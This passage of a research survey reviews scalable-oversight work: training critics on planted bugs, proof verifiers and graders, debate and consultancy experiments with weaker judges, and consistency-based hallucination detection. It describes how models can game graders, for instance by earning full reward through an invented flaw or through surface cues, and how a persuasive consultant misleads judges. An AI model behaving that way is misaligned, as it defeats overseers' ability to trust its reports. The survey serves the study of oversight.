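Two years later, OpenAI researchers used planted errors to train critics as well as to test them. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe the following procedure, which they call tampering:

1. A contractor adds a subtle bug to a program that ChatGPT has written, and describes the bug as if they had found it in a code review.
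2. The contractor runs an existing critic on the program, and checks that it misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. The contractor rates four critiques of the program, three from models and one made from their own description of the bug.
4. A reward model learns to predict these ratings, and reinforcement learning trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

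The planted bug gives the contractors something definite to look for. They agreed much more often on whether a critique named a particular bug than on which of two critiques was better overall. Critique models trained without tampered programs did much worse in automated tests on both planted and natural bugs.

The trained critic, CriticGPT, caught substantially more planted bugs than the reviewers OpenAI paid to check the same code. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program, and could run the code. The test, if anything, favoured them, because step 2 was meant to exclude bugs that were easy for a model but not those that were easy for a person. The researchers think the reviewers did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and also because they sometimes didn't know the libraries involved.

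McAleese and colleagues also trained discriminators to recognise tampered code. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. A critic can therefore point out flaws that a discriminator misses, so a discriminator is not a reliable measure of everything a model could detect.

### Finding more and inventing more

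CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. It did this less often than ChatGPT without the special training, but much more often than human reviewers. In one example, CriticGPT reviewed two short functions that encrypt and decrypt a message, and at least one of its warnings was false.

Longer critiques found more real bugs but also reported more that didn't exist. A made-up example shows why. Suppose each comment has a 30% chance of naming the planted bug and a 20% chance of describing a bug that doesn't exist, independently of the other comments. Going from one comment to five raises the chance of finding the planted bug from 30% to 83% (1 − 0.7⁵) and the chance of at least one false report from 20% to 67% (1 − 0.8⁵).

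The researchers controlled this trade by generating 28 candidate critiques for each program and choosing the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + *λ* · number of passages criticised.

A larger *λ* favours longer critiques. The researchers could not say which value would be best for training, because they would have had to collect ratings and train a model again for each one.

People who worked with CriticGPT wrote reviews about as complete as those CriticGPT wrote alone, but with fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. They started with its comments already filled in, and often deleted some, but added new ones less often.

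Deleting comments helps if people can recognise false ones. In the example with five comments, suppose the reviewer deletes three quarters of the false comments and a tenth of the comments that identify the bug. The review then contains a comment identifying the bug 79% of the time and a false comment only 23% of the time. Shortening the critique can't achieve this, because it removes true and false comments alike.

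Critiques no longer helped significantly on difficult problems from programming contests. Contractors saw one program that passed all the tests and one that failed, with a critique of each, and had 20 minutes to choose the correct program without running either. The researchers had generated many programs to find wrong ones that were hard to recognise, but they sampled only one critique of each program. They suspect that this difference in effort explains the result.

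### Planted bugs and natural bugs

A critic that finds planted bugs may be worse at finding the mistakes that models actually make. McAleese and colleagues compared their planted bugs with natural ones that a person had found during ordinary work on ChatGPT. The planted bugs were more severe on average, and human reviewers found them harder to catch. The difference in difficulty is partly due to selection, because the natural set contained only bugs that somebody had already caught.

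Training on planted bugs also affected what the critic reported. With reinforcement learning but no search for longer critiques, CriticGPT learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Its performance relative to ChatGPT was better on planted bugs than on natural ones. On natural bugs, raters still preferred the full version's critiques to human ones 63% of the time, compared with more than 80% on planted bugs.

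Neither set includes natural bugs that nobody had noticed. To look for some, the researchers ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated as flawless, most of which were not about code. When the critic reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, they found that the critique had identified a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second person reviewed flawless-rated answers without critiques, the ratings were similarly low only 6% of the time. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the first covers only answers that the critic had flagged. Still, critics can evidently find errors that people miss, even in kinds of tasks the critics were not trained on.

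The programs in these tests were short, and many of the planted bugs could be described by pointing to one passage. The researchers did not test bugs spread over many parts of a large program, and such bugs may be harder to find and to explain.

### Checking whether reported flaws are real

Mathematical proofs are a good test for critique models because nearly all the evidence is in the problem and the proof. A model may need to know standard theorems, but it does not need a hidden document or a new measurement, so if it misses an error, the reason is mostly that it lacks the ability to find it.

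Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to check proofs without reference solutions. Experts scored a set of model-written proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound overall but with minor errors or missing details, and 0 for fatally flawed. The model, which the researchers call a verifier, had to list the flaws in each proof and give a score. If the expert's score was *s* and the verifier's was *s*′, its reward was

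1 − |*s*′ − *s*|,

provided that the output had the right format.

A verifier can earn this reward in full without finding the real error. Suppose a proof deserves 0.5 because step 7 has a gap. If the verifier objects to step 3, which is correct, and gives 0.5, it still gets the full reward. It has learned nothing about step 7, and its critique will mislead anyone who reads it.

The researchers closed the loophole with a second model that checks the flaws the verifier reports. Experts rated a sample of the verifier's analyses on whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score, and the researchers trained the second model to predict these ratings. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the second model's rating, so a correct score supported by an invented flaw could receive no reward.

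The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier scored the proofs as accurately as before. However, the second model both supplied part of the training reward and measured the improvement. The verifier may therefore have learned in part to write analyses that this model rates highly, and their real accuracy may have risen less than their scores.

Checking a complaint is easier than finding a flaw, and the researchers used this to label new proofs automatically:

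1. The verifier analyses the same proof many times.
2. The model checks each analysis that reports a flaw several times, and accepts the analysis if most of the checks confirm it.
3. If enough accepted analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof gets that score.
4. If no reported flaw survives the checks, the proof gets a 1.
5. In any other case, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

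These labels completely replaced human ones in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgements.

Without step 2, repeated analysis would cause many false alarms. If a verifier wrongly objects to a good proof 1% of the time, and its attempts are independent, the proof has only a 53% chance (0.99⁶⁴) of getting through 64 attempts without an objection. Repetition helps only with flaws that the verifier can sometimes detect. If it detects a flaw 5% of the time, it has less than a 4% chance of missing that flaw in all 64 attempts.

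For the hardest contest problems, the system kept revising its proofs until one passed 64 checks in a row or it ran out of attempts. Human experts then graded the best proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students, where the best human score was 90. Every proof the experts accepted as a full solution had passed all 64 checks. When the system failed to solve a problem, it usually identified the real flaws in its proof. These results show that checking without references can work well on contest mathematics, although they measure the whole system rather than the verifier alone.

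### Proof graders with and without a reference solution

A reference solution can save a proof grader a great deal of work, even though the grader could in principle work out everything in it. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, measured how much this helps. Experts scored 435 model-written proofs of contest problems from 0 to 7. Six models then graded the proofs with a reference solution, with a marking scheme listing the points for each step, with both, or with neither. The table shows how many points each grader was off by on average.

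| Grader | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The reference solution alone reduced the average grading error by 0.1 to 0.6 points. The marking scheme helped much more, but that improvement overstates how much better the graders became at finding errors. The experts had used the same scheme, so it also showed the graders how many points the experts would probably deduct. When the researchers gave o3 a different scheme, its accuracy fell.

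Without a reference or a marking scheme, every grader scored proofs too high, by 0.9 to 2.6 points on average. o3 overscored the weakest proofs, which experts had scored from 0 to 2, by an average of 1.7 points. It also gave the best proofs lower scores than it did with both aids. Ma and colleagues conclude that a grader with neither aid has trouble judging how much progress a proof makes towards a solution.

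Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) found in *RefGrader* that models could reliably flag wrong proofs, including subtly wrong ones, but were poor at deciding how much partial credit to give them.

Even Ma and colleagues' best grader, which combined five runs of o3 with both aids, made characteristic mistakes. It gave too much credit to proofs that used sophisticated methods or followed the structure of the marking scheme, even when their central claims were false. It also treated some fatal errors as minor gaps. It graded other proofs too harshly, deducting points twice for one flaw or requiring justification for trivial steps.

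### Errors planted in proofs

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in correct solutions to six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They chose a target score for each proof and then damaged it in ways that the marking scheme would penalise. They used five main kinds of error:

- a logical gap, which was the most common
- a theorem that does not apply
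- a mistaken idea or construction
- a slip in a calculation
- a justification that leaves out some conditions

Two experts graded the 48 resulting proofs. Their agreement with each other was 0.76, using a version of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones. No model's agreement with the experts was above 0.53 when it was given only the problem and the proof, and all were below 0.70 even when also given the reference solution and marking scheme. The models included Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and newer ones may do better.

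The two aids raised agreement by 0.06 on average, and some small models did worse with them because they could not follow the reference solution. The small gain is surprising because each flawed proof was an edited version of the reference, so a grader with both texts could have looked for the differences.

Ospanov and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.6 plant errors, then criticise and revise its work until the proof seemed to deserve the target score. In a sample of 50 proofs, experts' scores were within one point of the target 83% of the time. Models graded these proofs slightly better than those with human-planted errors, by 0.07 on the agreement scale. Machine-planted errors take little work to produce, but a test made from them may be a little too easy.

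The researchers then trained two Qwen models on the machine-planted errors. With the reference and marking scheme, the smaller model's agreement rose from 0.02 to 0.35 and the larger model's from 0.36 to 0.47. With only the problem and the proof, both models were close to chance even after training. The smaller model's agreement went from 0.06 to 0.07 and the larger model's from −0.11 to 0.06.

### Graders that recognise the style of a wrong proof

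A grader can also do well on a test without reading the mathematics. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on a set of human-labelled proofs, some correct and some with naturally occurring errors. Its simple rule rejects any proof whose problem contains the word "triangle", and accepts any other proof only if the text contains a line of three hyphens.

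This rule was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. It worked because models often fail at geometry, and because the models that wrote the most correct proofs also often separated sections with hyphens. The labels came from humans who were right an estimated 90.4% of the time, so the test could hardly distinguish between strong graders, one of which already scored 87.7%.

The researchers therefore added a test with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each model on each problem, so the grader could not use the topic or a model's writing habits to tell which solutions were right. The problems had numerical answers, which the researchers knew but the grader did not. They then trained a small Qwen model to grade proofs and measured its precision, the share of accepted solutions that were correct.

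| Precision | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Contest proofs | 23% | 54% |
| Balanced set with numerical answers | 60% | 63% |

On the balanced set, accepting solutions at random would give 50% precision, and the improvement was within the margin of error. The researchers suspect that the grader had mostly learned to recognise proofs that look incomplete, not to check the mathematics.

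In the same experiment, giving the untrained grader a marking scheme raised its precision on the balanced set from 60% to 92%, presumably because the scheme revealed the correct number. On contest proofs, precision rose only from 23% to 24%. A grader that knows the right answer can easily reject a wrong one, but it still has to check whether each step of a proof is valid.

### Errors that experts have marked

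A grader can reach the correct verdict without finding the real flaw. Recchia and colleagues tested these two abilities separately, using the expert-checked material they assembled for *FindTheFlaws*. Some of the errors in it are natural, such as those in GPT-4's answers to difficult medical questions. Others are planted, such as those in arguments for wrong answers to graduate-level science questions. GPT-4 drafted these arguments, and experts rewrote most of them to make the errors more likely to fool a non-expert.

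The researchers also had human experts do the same tasks as the models on several of the datasets. The first column below is the share of items the experts rightly classified as correct or flawed. The second is the share of flawed items for which they described the same error as the existing expert notes.

| Material | Right verdict | Right flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to hard medical questions | 58% | 34% |
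| Sentences in legal arguments | 90% | 59% |
| Explanations of whether a program is correct | 92% | 60% |
| Sentences in arguments about surgery | 91% | 85% |
| Sentences in arguments about Lojban grammar | 92% | 87% |

Lojban is an artificial language with strict grammatical rules, which may be why experts agreed so closely on what was wrong. The lower figures in medicine and law may partly reflect real disagreement among experts. A language model decided whether two descriptions referred to the same error, which adds some uncertainty.

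Models also differed more in how well they identified flaws than in how well they judged correctness. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but clearly worse at identifying the error. The best models of early 2025 matched or beat the human experts on most of the material, except on Lojban, where all of them did much worse.

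The hardest errors to identify were in explanations that reached the right conclusion for the wrong reasons. For example, an explanation may correctly report that a program has a bug but blame a line that works. Human experts identified the faults in only 26% of these explanations, and the models also did much worse on them than on other explanations of code. Because the conclusion is right, graders can't infer from it that there is an error, as they could from a wrong one. A test that compares only the final verdict with an answer key would miss these errors.

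Recchia and colleagues caution that planted errors may not resemble the errors of a model trying to deceive its grader. Their experts tried to fool non-experts, and the contractors who tampered with code looked for bugs that a particular critic would miss. A model trained against a grader could search through far more outputs for errors that the grader misses.

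## Debate experiments in which the right answer is hidden from the judge

A critic can report flaws that don't exist, so someone has to decide which of its complaints to believe. In a debate, a judge makes that decision after hearing both sides. Only experiments can show how close real debaters and judges come to the ideal ones in the theorems.

The usual experiment starts with a question that has two possible answers, one of them correct. Two copies of a strong model each argue for one answer, often over three rounds. A weaker judge, either a person or a model, reads the arguments and chooses. Only the experimenters know the correct answer, which they use to score the judge.

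These experiments then compare debate with simpler arrangements. In direct answering, the judge works alone. In consultancy, one model argues for an answer with no opponent, and the judge can usually question it. Experimenters normally assign the consultant the correct answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%.

In open consultancy, the model argues for whichever answer it prefers. This is closer to how people use chatbots, and it is harder for debate to beat, because a judge who trusts a good model will usually pick the right answer.

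### Debates about a passage the judge cannot read

For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited members of a university debate team to argue about texts that the judge could not read. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Human debaters were more skilled than AI ones, and their skill improved the results of debate but worsened those of consultancy. Zhang and colleagues point out that many of the judges' errors in the human consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

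In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models debate hard questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text exactly. The judge was told to trust only the marked quotations. Debaters could therefore quote selectively but couldn't pass off an invented quotation as verified.

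| Judge | Alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This made judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. A more persuasive consultant convinces the judge more often whether it is right or wrong, and if it always succeeded, the judge would be right 50% of the time. In debates both sides became more persuasive, but the side with the correct answer gained more.

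Debate may have helped in these experiments mainly by giving the judge relevant lines from a story it could not read. Suppose the question is why a character left the ship, and one debater quotes her saying that the captain had lied to her. The judge can use that line without any skill at weighing arguments. A consultant can also quote the story, but when it is defending the wrong answer it has an incentive to leave that line out. A model that could read the whole story scored 93%, compared with 76% for a model judge that relied on debate.

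Finding evidence is useful, since nobody can read a million documents to check one answer. But these experiments don't show that debate helps a judge find an error in material the judge can already see.

### Smaller gains when nothing is hidden

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports a broader test with nine sets of questions. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones. On the three sets in which the article was hidden from the judge, most judges did better with debate than alone, but every judge did best when it could read the article.

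On the other sets, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate gave GPT-3.5 a small advantage over answering alone but gave Gemini 1.0 Pro no clear advantage. It worsened the performance of the weakest judge and of Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself. Reducing the debate from three rounds to one made no significant difference.

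Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. Kenton and colleagues caution that consultancy is a weak baseline, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. They therefore also looked at cases where the model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, which was correct for 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. Judges mostly agreed with the model when it had no opponent, even if it was wrong. Adding an opponent made them much better at rejecting wrong answers and somewhat worse at accepting correct ones, and did not improve their overall accuracy.

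For example, suppose the model is right 88% of the time. Without an opponent, the judge accepts 95% of correct answers and rejects 20% of wrong ones. With an opponent, it accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 50% of wrong ones. Accuracy falls slightly, from 86% to 85%, but balanced accuracy rises from 57.5% to 70%. Balanced accuracy is more relevant if the judge's verdicts are used to train the model.

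### A judge who can see the whole task

The most informative test of debate in which the judge sees everything the debaters see comes from Elasky and colleagues (May 2026). They had a model, the proposer, write its own answer to a problem, and a critic then said whether it agreed. Both sides argued for the positions they had chosen over two rounds, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was correct. They compared this with open consultancy, in which the judge saw the same proposer's answer and its defence but heard from no critic.

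The problems included 976 programming problems, for which hidden tests determined whether a program was correct. The other 120 were puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver sees several pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in a pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. An answer counts as correct only if every cell is right.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect". A judge therefore gains little by accepting everything.

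| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain from debate, points | Wrong answers accepted, consultancy | Wrong answers accepted, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 61% | 33% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 49% | 22% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 70% | 47% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 42% | 42% |
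| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 38% | 43% |

Debate helped on three pairings and made no significant difference on two. On the three that improved, wrong acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points as a share of all verdicts, which is how the paper reports them. The last two columns divide those shares by the approximate share of answers that were wrong, to estimate how often judges accepted a wrong answer. That rate fell substantially, but judges in the successful debates still accepted between a fifth and a half of the wrong answers. Rejections of correct answers hardly changed.

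### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for debate to help. The critic has to be better at telling correct answers from wrong ones than a judge that sees only the problem and the answer. The judge also has to check the critic's claims rather than just treat them as another opinion.

One programming problem shows how the judge decided with and without a critic. The task was to build a tree with *n* nodes so that the sizes of all its subtrees add up to a given total *s*. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, when every other node is attached directly to the root. The program rejected only totals below *n*, so it accepted some impossible ones. Without a critic, the judge worked through the examples in the problem statement, found that the program handled them correctly, and approved it. When a critic explained the true minimum, the judge tried a three-node tree,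 which neither debater had used. The smallest possible total for that tree is five, but the program accepted a smaller one, so the judge rejected the program.

On another problem, with gpt-oss-20B as the judge, the critic correctly pointed out that the program failed when the input was zero. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for zero, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

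The same difference appears more widely in the judges' written reasons. In the three pairings that benefited, judges did some checking themselves in 91% to 100% of the correct verdicts reviewed from full debates. For gpt-oss-20B, the share fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate, and for Qwen3-4B it fell from 67% to 53%. These judges seem to have left the checking to others when a critic was present. A language model classified the reasons and no person checked its work, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but classification errors are unlikely to explain a drop of 51 points.

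In the two pairings that did not benefit, the critic was also no better than the judge at checking answers. In all five pairings, the strong model was better at checking answers than at producing them, as is commonly hoped. This did not guarantee that a critic would help, because a critic adds something only if it checks better than the judge already does.

The gains also shrank when the judge improved. Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters. The score with consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.81, while the score with debate stayed at about 0.84, so the gain fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. Giving the original judge simpler instructions cut its gain from 14.0 points to 7.3, which is the safer estimate for that pairing. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and look for a failing input, which seems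 to have led it to reject correct programs when it had no critic. In one case, it overruled a proposer and a critic who were both right, inventing a bug that a line in the program prevented.

### One objection did most of the work

Removing all the speeches after the critic's opening assessment made no measurable difference. On the pairings that benefited from debate, judges reached the same verdict with and without those speeches in 94% to 99% of cases. Adding a second consultant, who wrote and defended a separate answer, did not close the gap with debate on the two code pairings where it was tried. The benefit came from an independent check, and neither further argument nor more text from the proposer's side replaced it.

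The result is therefore better evidence for critics than for debate as the theorems describe it. In theory, each further round narrows the dispute until the judge can settle it. The problems in this experiment were short enough for one objection to identify the flaw, but longer tasks might need the extra rounds. The experiment also did not train any models to debate, so it does not show whether rebuttals help in training.

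With a helpful critic, the judge's score came within three points of the critic's own. The critic's verdict alone would have been about as good, so the reason to keep a separate judge is to avoid having to trust the critic. This experiment did not test whether a judge protects against a deceptive critic, because no critic was trying to deceive the judge.

Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Whenever one condition failed, so did the other, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. Both pairings without a gain were on code and involved less capable models, which leaves overall ability as another possible explanation. A benefit of three to five points could also have gone undetected in those pairings.

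All these scores depend on a correct answer key, and debate can also expose errors in the key. Elasky and colleagues ran debates on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, and found that the official tests sometimes rejected programs that followed the instructions. One task's instructions defined a date range as including both its first and last day, so 1 to 10 January should count as ten days, but the tests required nine. An automated review that drew on the debate transcripts flagged problems in 57% of the tasks. If the tests are faulty, a critic can win by predicting that a program will fail a test it should have passed.

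### People consulting a strong model

Two human studies from July 2025 set a harder standard by comparing help for the judge with open consultancy. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used two-option questions about law, medicine or surgery, and the artificial language Lojban. The model's answers were right 75% of the time, and participants knew that it was right most of the time but not always.

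In the first study, 192 people answered questions with the help of GPT-3.5. Half first read arguments from the model for both answers, much like a debate with one round. Across both groups, people were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, still below the model's 75%. Those who read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, which was not a significant difference. The arguments did help when the model was wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

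The second study gave people more time and better sources. Each of 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes checking each one on the web. Half also received a list of research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them test its answers. The freelancers were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it. Accepting every GPT-4 answer would have scored 75%. Ten people who searched the web without AI help scored 73%, but that group is too small for a close comparison.

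The lists were not very good, since experts thought only about 40% of the questions would help a non-expert. Recchia and colleagues also blame confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to give it too much weight. People were more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing research than before, even when those answers were wrong. This also happened in a later group that earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

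This bias is hard to avoid because a wrong answer can contain many true statements. Suppose that 75% of answers are right, that every claim in a right answer is true, and that 80% of the claims in a wrong one are true. Confirming one claim picked at random raises the chance that the answer is right only from 75% to 79%, so a reader who takes that claim as proof of the whole answer becomes far too confident. Some increase is still reasonable, so rising confidence in wrong answers does not alone prove bias. People's confidence also rose less when the answer was wrong than when it was right, which suggests that their research helped somewhat.

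Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the earlier trial in which people using a chatbot did better than either the chatbot or people alone. On the exam questions, participants were less likely to be right after longer conversations. Many may have answered for themselves when they knew the subject and trusted the chatbot when they did not. That strategy can do better than either partner alone without anyone detecting a false argument, but it becomes less useful as models learn what people know. This explanation isn't certain, because the longer conversations may have been about harder questions.

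### Judges with a false belief

The most recent evidence from human judges is more favourable to debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants started with a true general belief about the subject and half with a false one. Each then chose between two more specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

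Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate. With a consultant assigned to one side, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is within the range of chance. The debate group started well below 50%, and because it had only roughly 90 people, its final 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. The study shows that debate can correct some mistaken beliefs, but not that it makes people reliable judges. It also did not compare debate with open consultancy, which is a harder test.

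People's judgements after reading a debate were more often right when they were confident. Across two groups of readers, 61% of all judgements were right. Among the 28% of judgements made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were right. A system could accept these high-confidence judgements and send the rest to an expert.

Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall was not statistically significant. Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a true or a false general belief before the debate. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy then rose from 91% to 93% with a true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with a false one. The debate moved the model slightly further towards the belief it had been given, much as web research moved the freelancers further towards what they already believed. Other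 models corrected some false beliefs, but the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, only rose from 4% to 20%.

### Scoring how much honesty pays

Comparing these procedures by judge accuracy can be misleading. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates this with OpenTrust, a procedure in which a model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, the model tested argued for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore score over 90%, even though it involves no oversight and a model that lied would do just as well under it.

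They propose to measure the agent score difference instead, which is how much better a model does by arguing for the truth. Let *p*<sub>T</sub> be the probability that the judge gives to the true answer after a model has argued for it, and *p*<sub>F</sub> the probability that the judge gives to the false answer after a model has argued for that. Then

agent score difference = log *p*<sub>T</sub> − log *p*<sub>F</sub>.

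If the judge believes an honest model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of these probabilities is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the difference is zero. The two probabilities need not add up to 1 because they come from separate conversations. In a debate between identical models that speak at the same time, they do add up to 1 because the judge reads the same transcript in both cases. A judge who gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 then gives the false one 0.2, and the difference is about 1.39.

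Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues ran such an experiment on 100 school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Some of the models that argued had a calculator, which the judge lacked. Debate rewarded honesty the most. Consultancy did worse than either letting the judge answer alone or showing it a single argument without conversation, so questioning the consultant seems to have made this judge easier to mislead.

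The measure still needs an answer key, because the experimenters have to tell the model which side is true. It also assumes that a model told to lie argues as well as one that lies for its own reasons. Current models have been trained to be honest and may be poor liars, which would make every procedure look safer than it is.

Engels and colleagues studied in 2025 whether debate keeps working as the gap between debaters and judges grows. They used four games between a stronger and a weaker system and measured ability by Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results. Elasky and colleagues report that debate gave the weaker side the best chance of successful oversight at a given gap, but that the chance fell in all four games as the stronger system improved. More capable judges also did better in the debates. Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions did not get harder, so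 those judges may have known more of the answers.

### What an opponent can and cannot expose

A judge working without a critic often checks an answer only against the explanation given with it. On one ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, the proposer claimed that the output consisted of four copies of the input, some of them flipped. Without a critic, the judge accepted a grid with 165 wrong cells because it matched this description. In the debate, the critic objected to the repeated copies but later dropped the objection. The judge went back to the example grids, found that each output contained the input only once, and rejected the answer. In at least 89% of the wrong acceptances reviewed on these puzzles, the judge adopted the proposer's rule without testing it against the examples.

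An opponent is therefore most useful for errors that are easy to confirm once pointed out, such as an input that makes a program fail, an example that breaks a proposed rule, or a line that a consultant left out. An opponent can also introduce errors. Critics objected to a correct answer in 3% to 11% of all programming cases but in less than 2% of the puzzles. A judge who cannot run a program may believe a false account of what it does, so letting the judge run it should help.

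An opposing debater, like a lone grader, can't reveal a fact that nobody in the debate can establish. It also has little reason to object to accurate evidence that steers the judge's opinion on another subject, which is the problem Holland and colleagues describe.

Mistakes that both sides share are probably more common. They can't affect the result in most of these experiments, because one of the two answers is always correct and one debater has to argue for it. In practice, both answers may be wrong. The critics in the May 2026 experiment were free to agree, and they endorsed between about a fifth and just over half of the wrong answers, depending on the pairing. In a pilot debate about sharing candy among 25 students, the proposer misread the problem and answered 300. The critic found the arithmetic correct and agreed, so the judge had no objection to examine.

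## Agreement between models as a substitute for an answer key

Agreement between models is often good evidence that an answer is right, because a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. If two people add up a long column of figures separately and both get 4,317, they are probably right. But a critic that agrees with a wrong answer, as in the debate about sharing candy, leaves the judge worse informed than before.

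How strongly agreement between models suggests a correct answer depends on how their errors are distributed. Suppose two models each answer 60% of questions correctly, err independently, and choose at random from the same ten wrong answers when they err. They agree on the right answer to 36% of questions and on a wrong one to only 1.6%, so an answer they agree on has a 96% chance of being right. If each question instead has one tempting wrong answer that both models choose whenever they err, they agree on a wrong answer 16% of the time, and the chance falls to 69%. If they also err on the same questions, they always agree, and the chance is 60%, the same as for either model alone.

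### Repeated answers from one model

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can give different answers to the same question. The simplest way to use this variation is self-consistency, which means asking the question several times and keeping the most common answer. Developers can also train models on the most common answers.

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, applied the idea to longer texts:

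1. A model writes a passage, such as a short biography.
2. The same model writes 20 more passages in response to the same request, with more randomness.
3. For each sentence in the original passage, a language model decides whether each of the 20 others supports it.
4. The sentence's score is the share of the 20 that do not support it, with unclear verdicts counted as half.

If 17 of the 20 biographies fail to support a stated birthplace, the score is 0.85, and the birthplace is probably invented.

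Manakul and colleagues tested this on 238 passages by GPT-3, mostly biographies, in which people had labelled all 1,908 sentences. Averaged over a passage, the scores correlated at 0.78 with the human labels. The best score based on the probabilities GPT-3 assigned to its own words reached 0.58. When the researchers compared each sentence with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of the 20 samples, the correlation rose to 0.86.

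Comparing short answers raises a different problem, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" differ in wording but not in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group the answers by meaning. They sample ten answers and put two in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. If *p*(*c*) is the probability of an answer in group *c*, which can be estimated by the share of samples in that group, then

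semantic entropy = −Σ *p*(*c*) · ln *p*(*c*).

Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, and ten answers with ten different meanings give 2.30. "Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" gives the example of a model that sometimes correctly names the target of the drug sotorasib as KRAS G12C and sometimes says KRAS G12D. If ten answers split six to four between the two, the entropy is 0.67.

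Farquhar and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where random guessing scores 0.5. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy that ignores meaning. The method can group answers incorrectly. In one case it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and flagged a correct answer about the launch of a television service.

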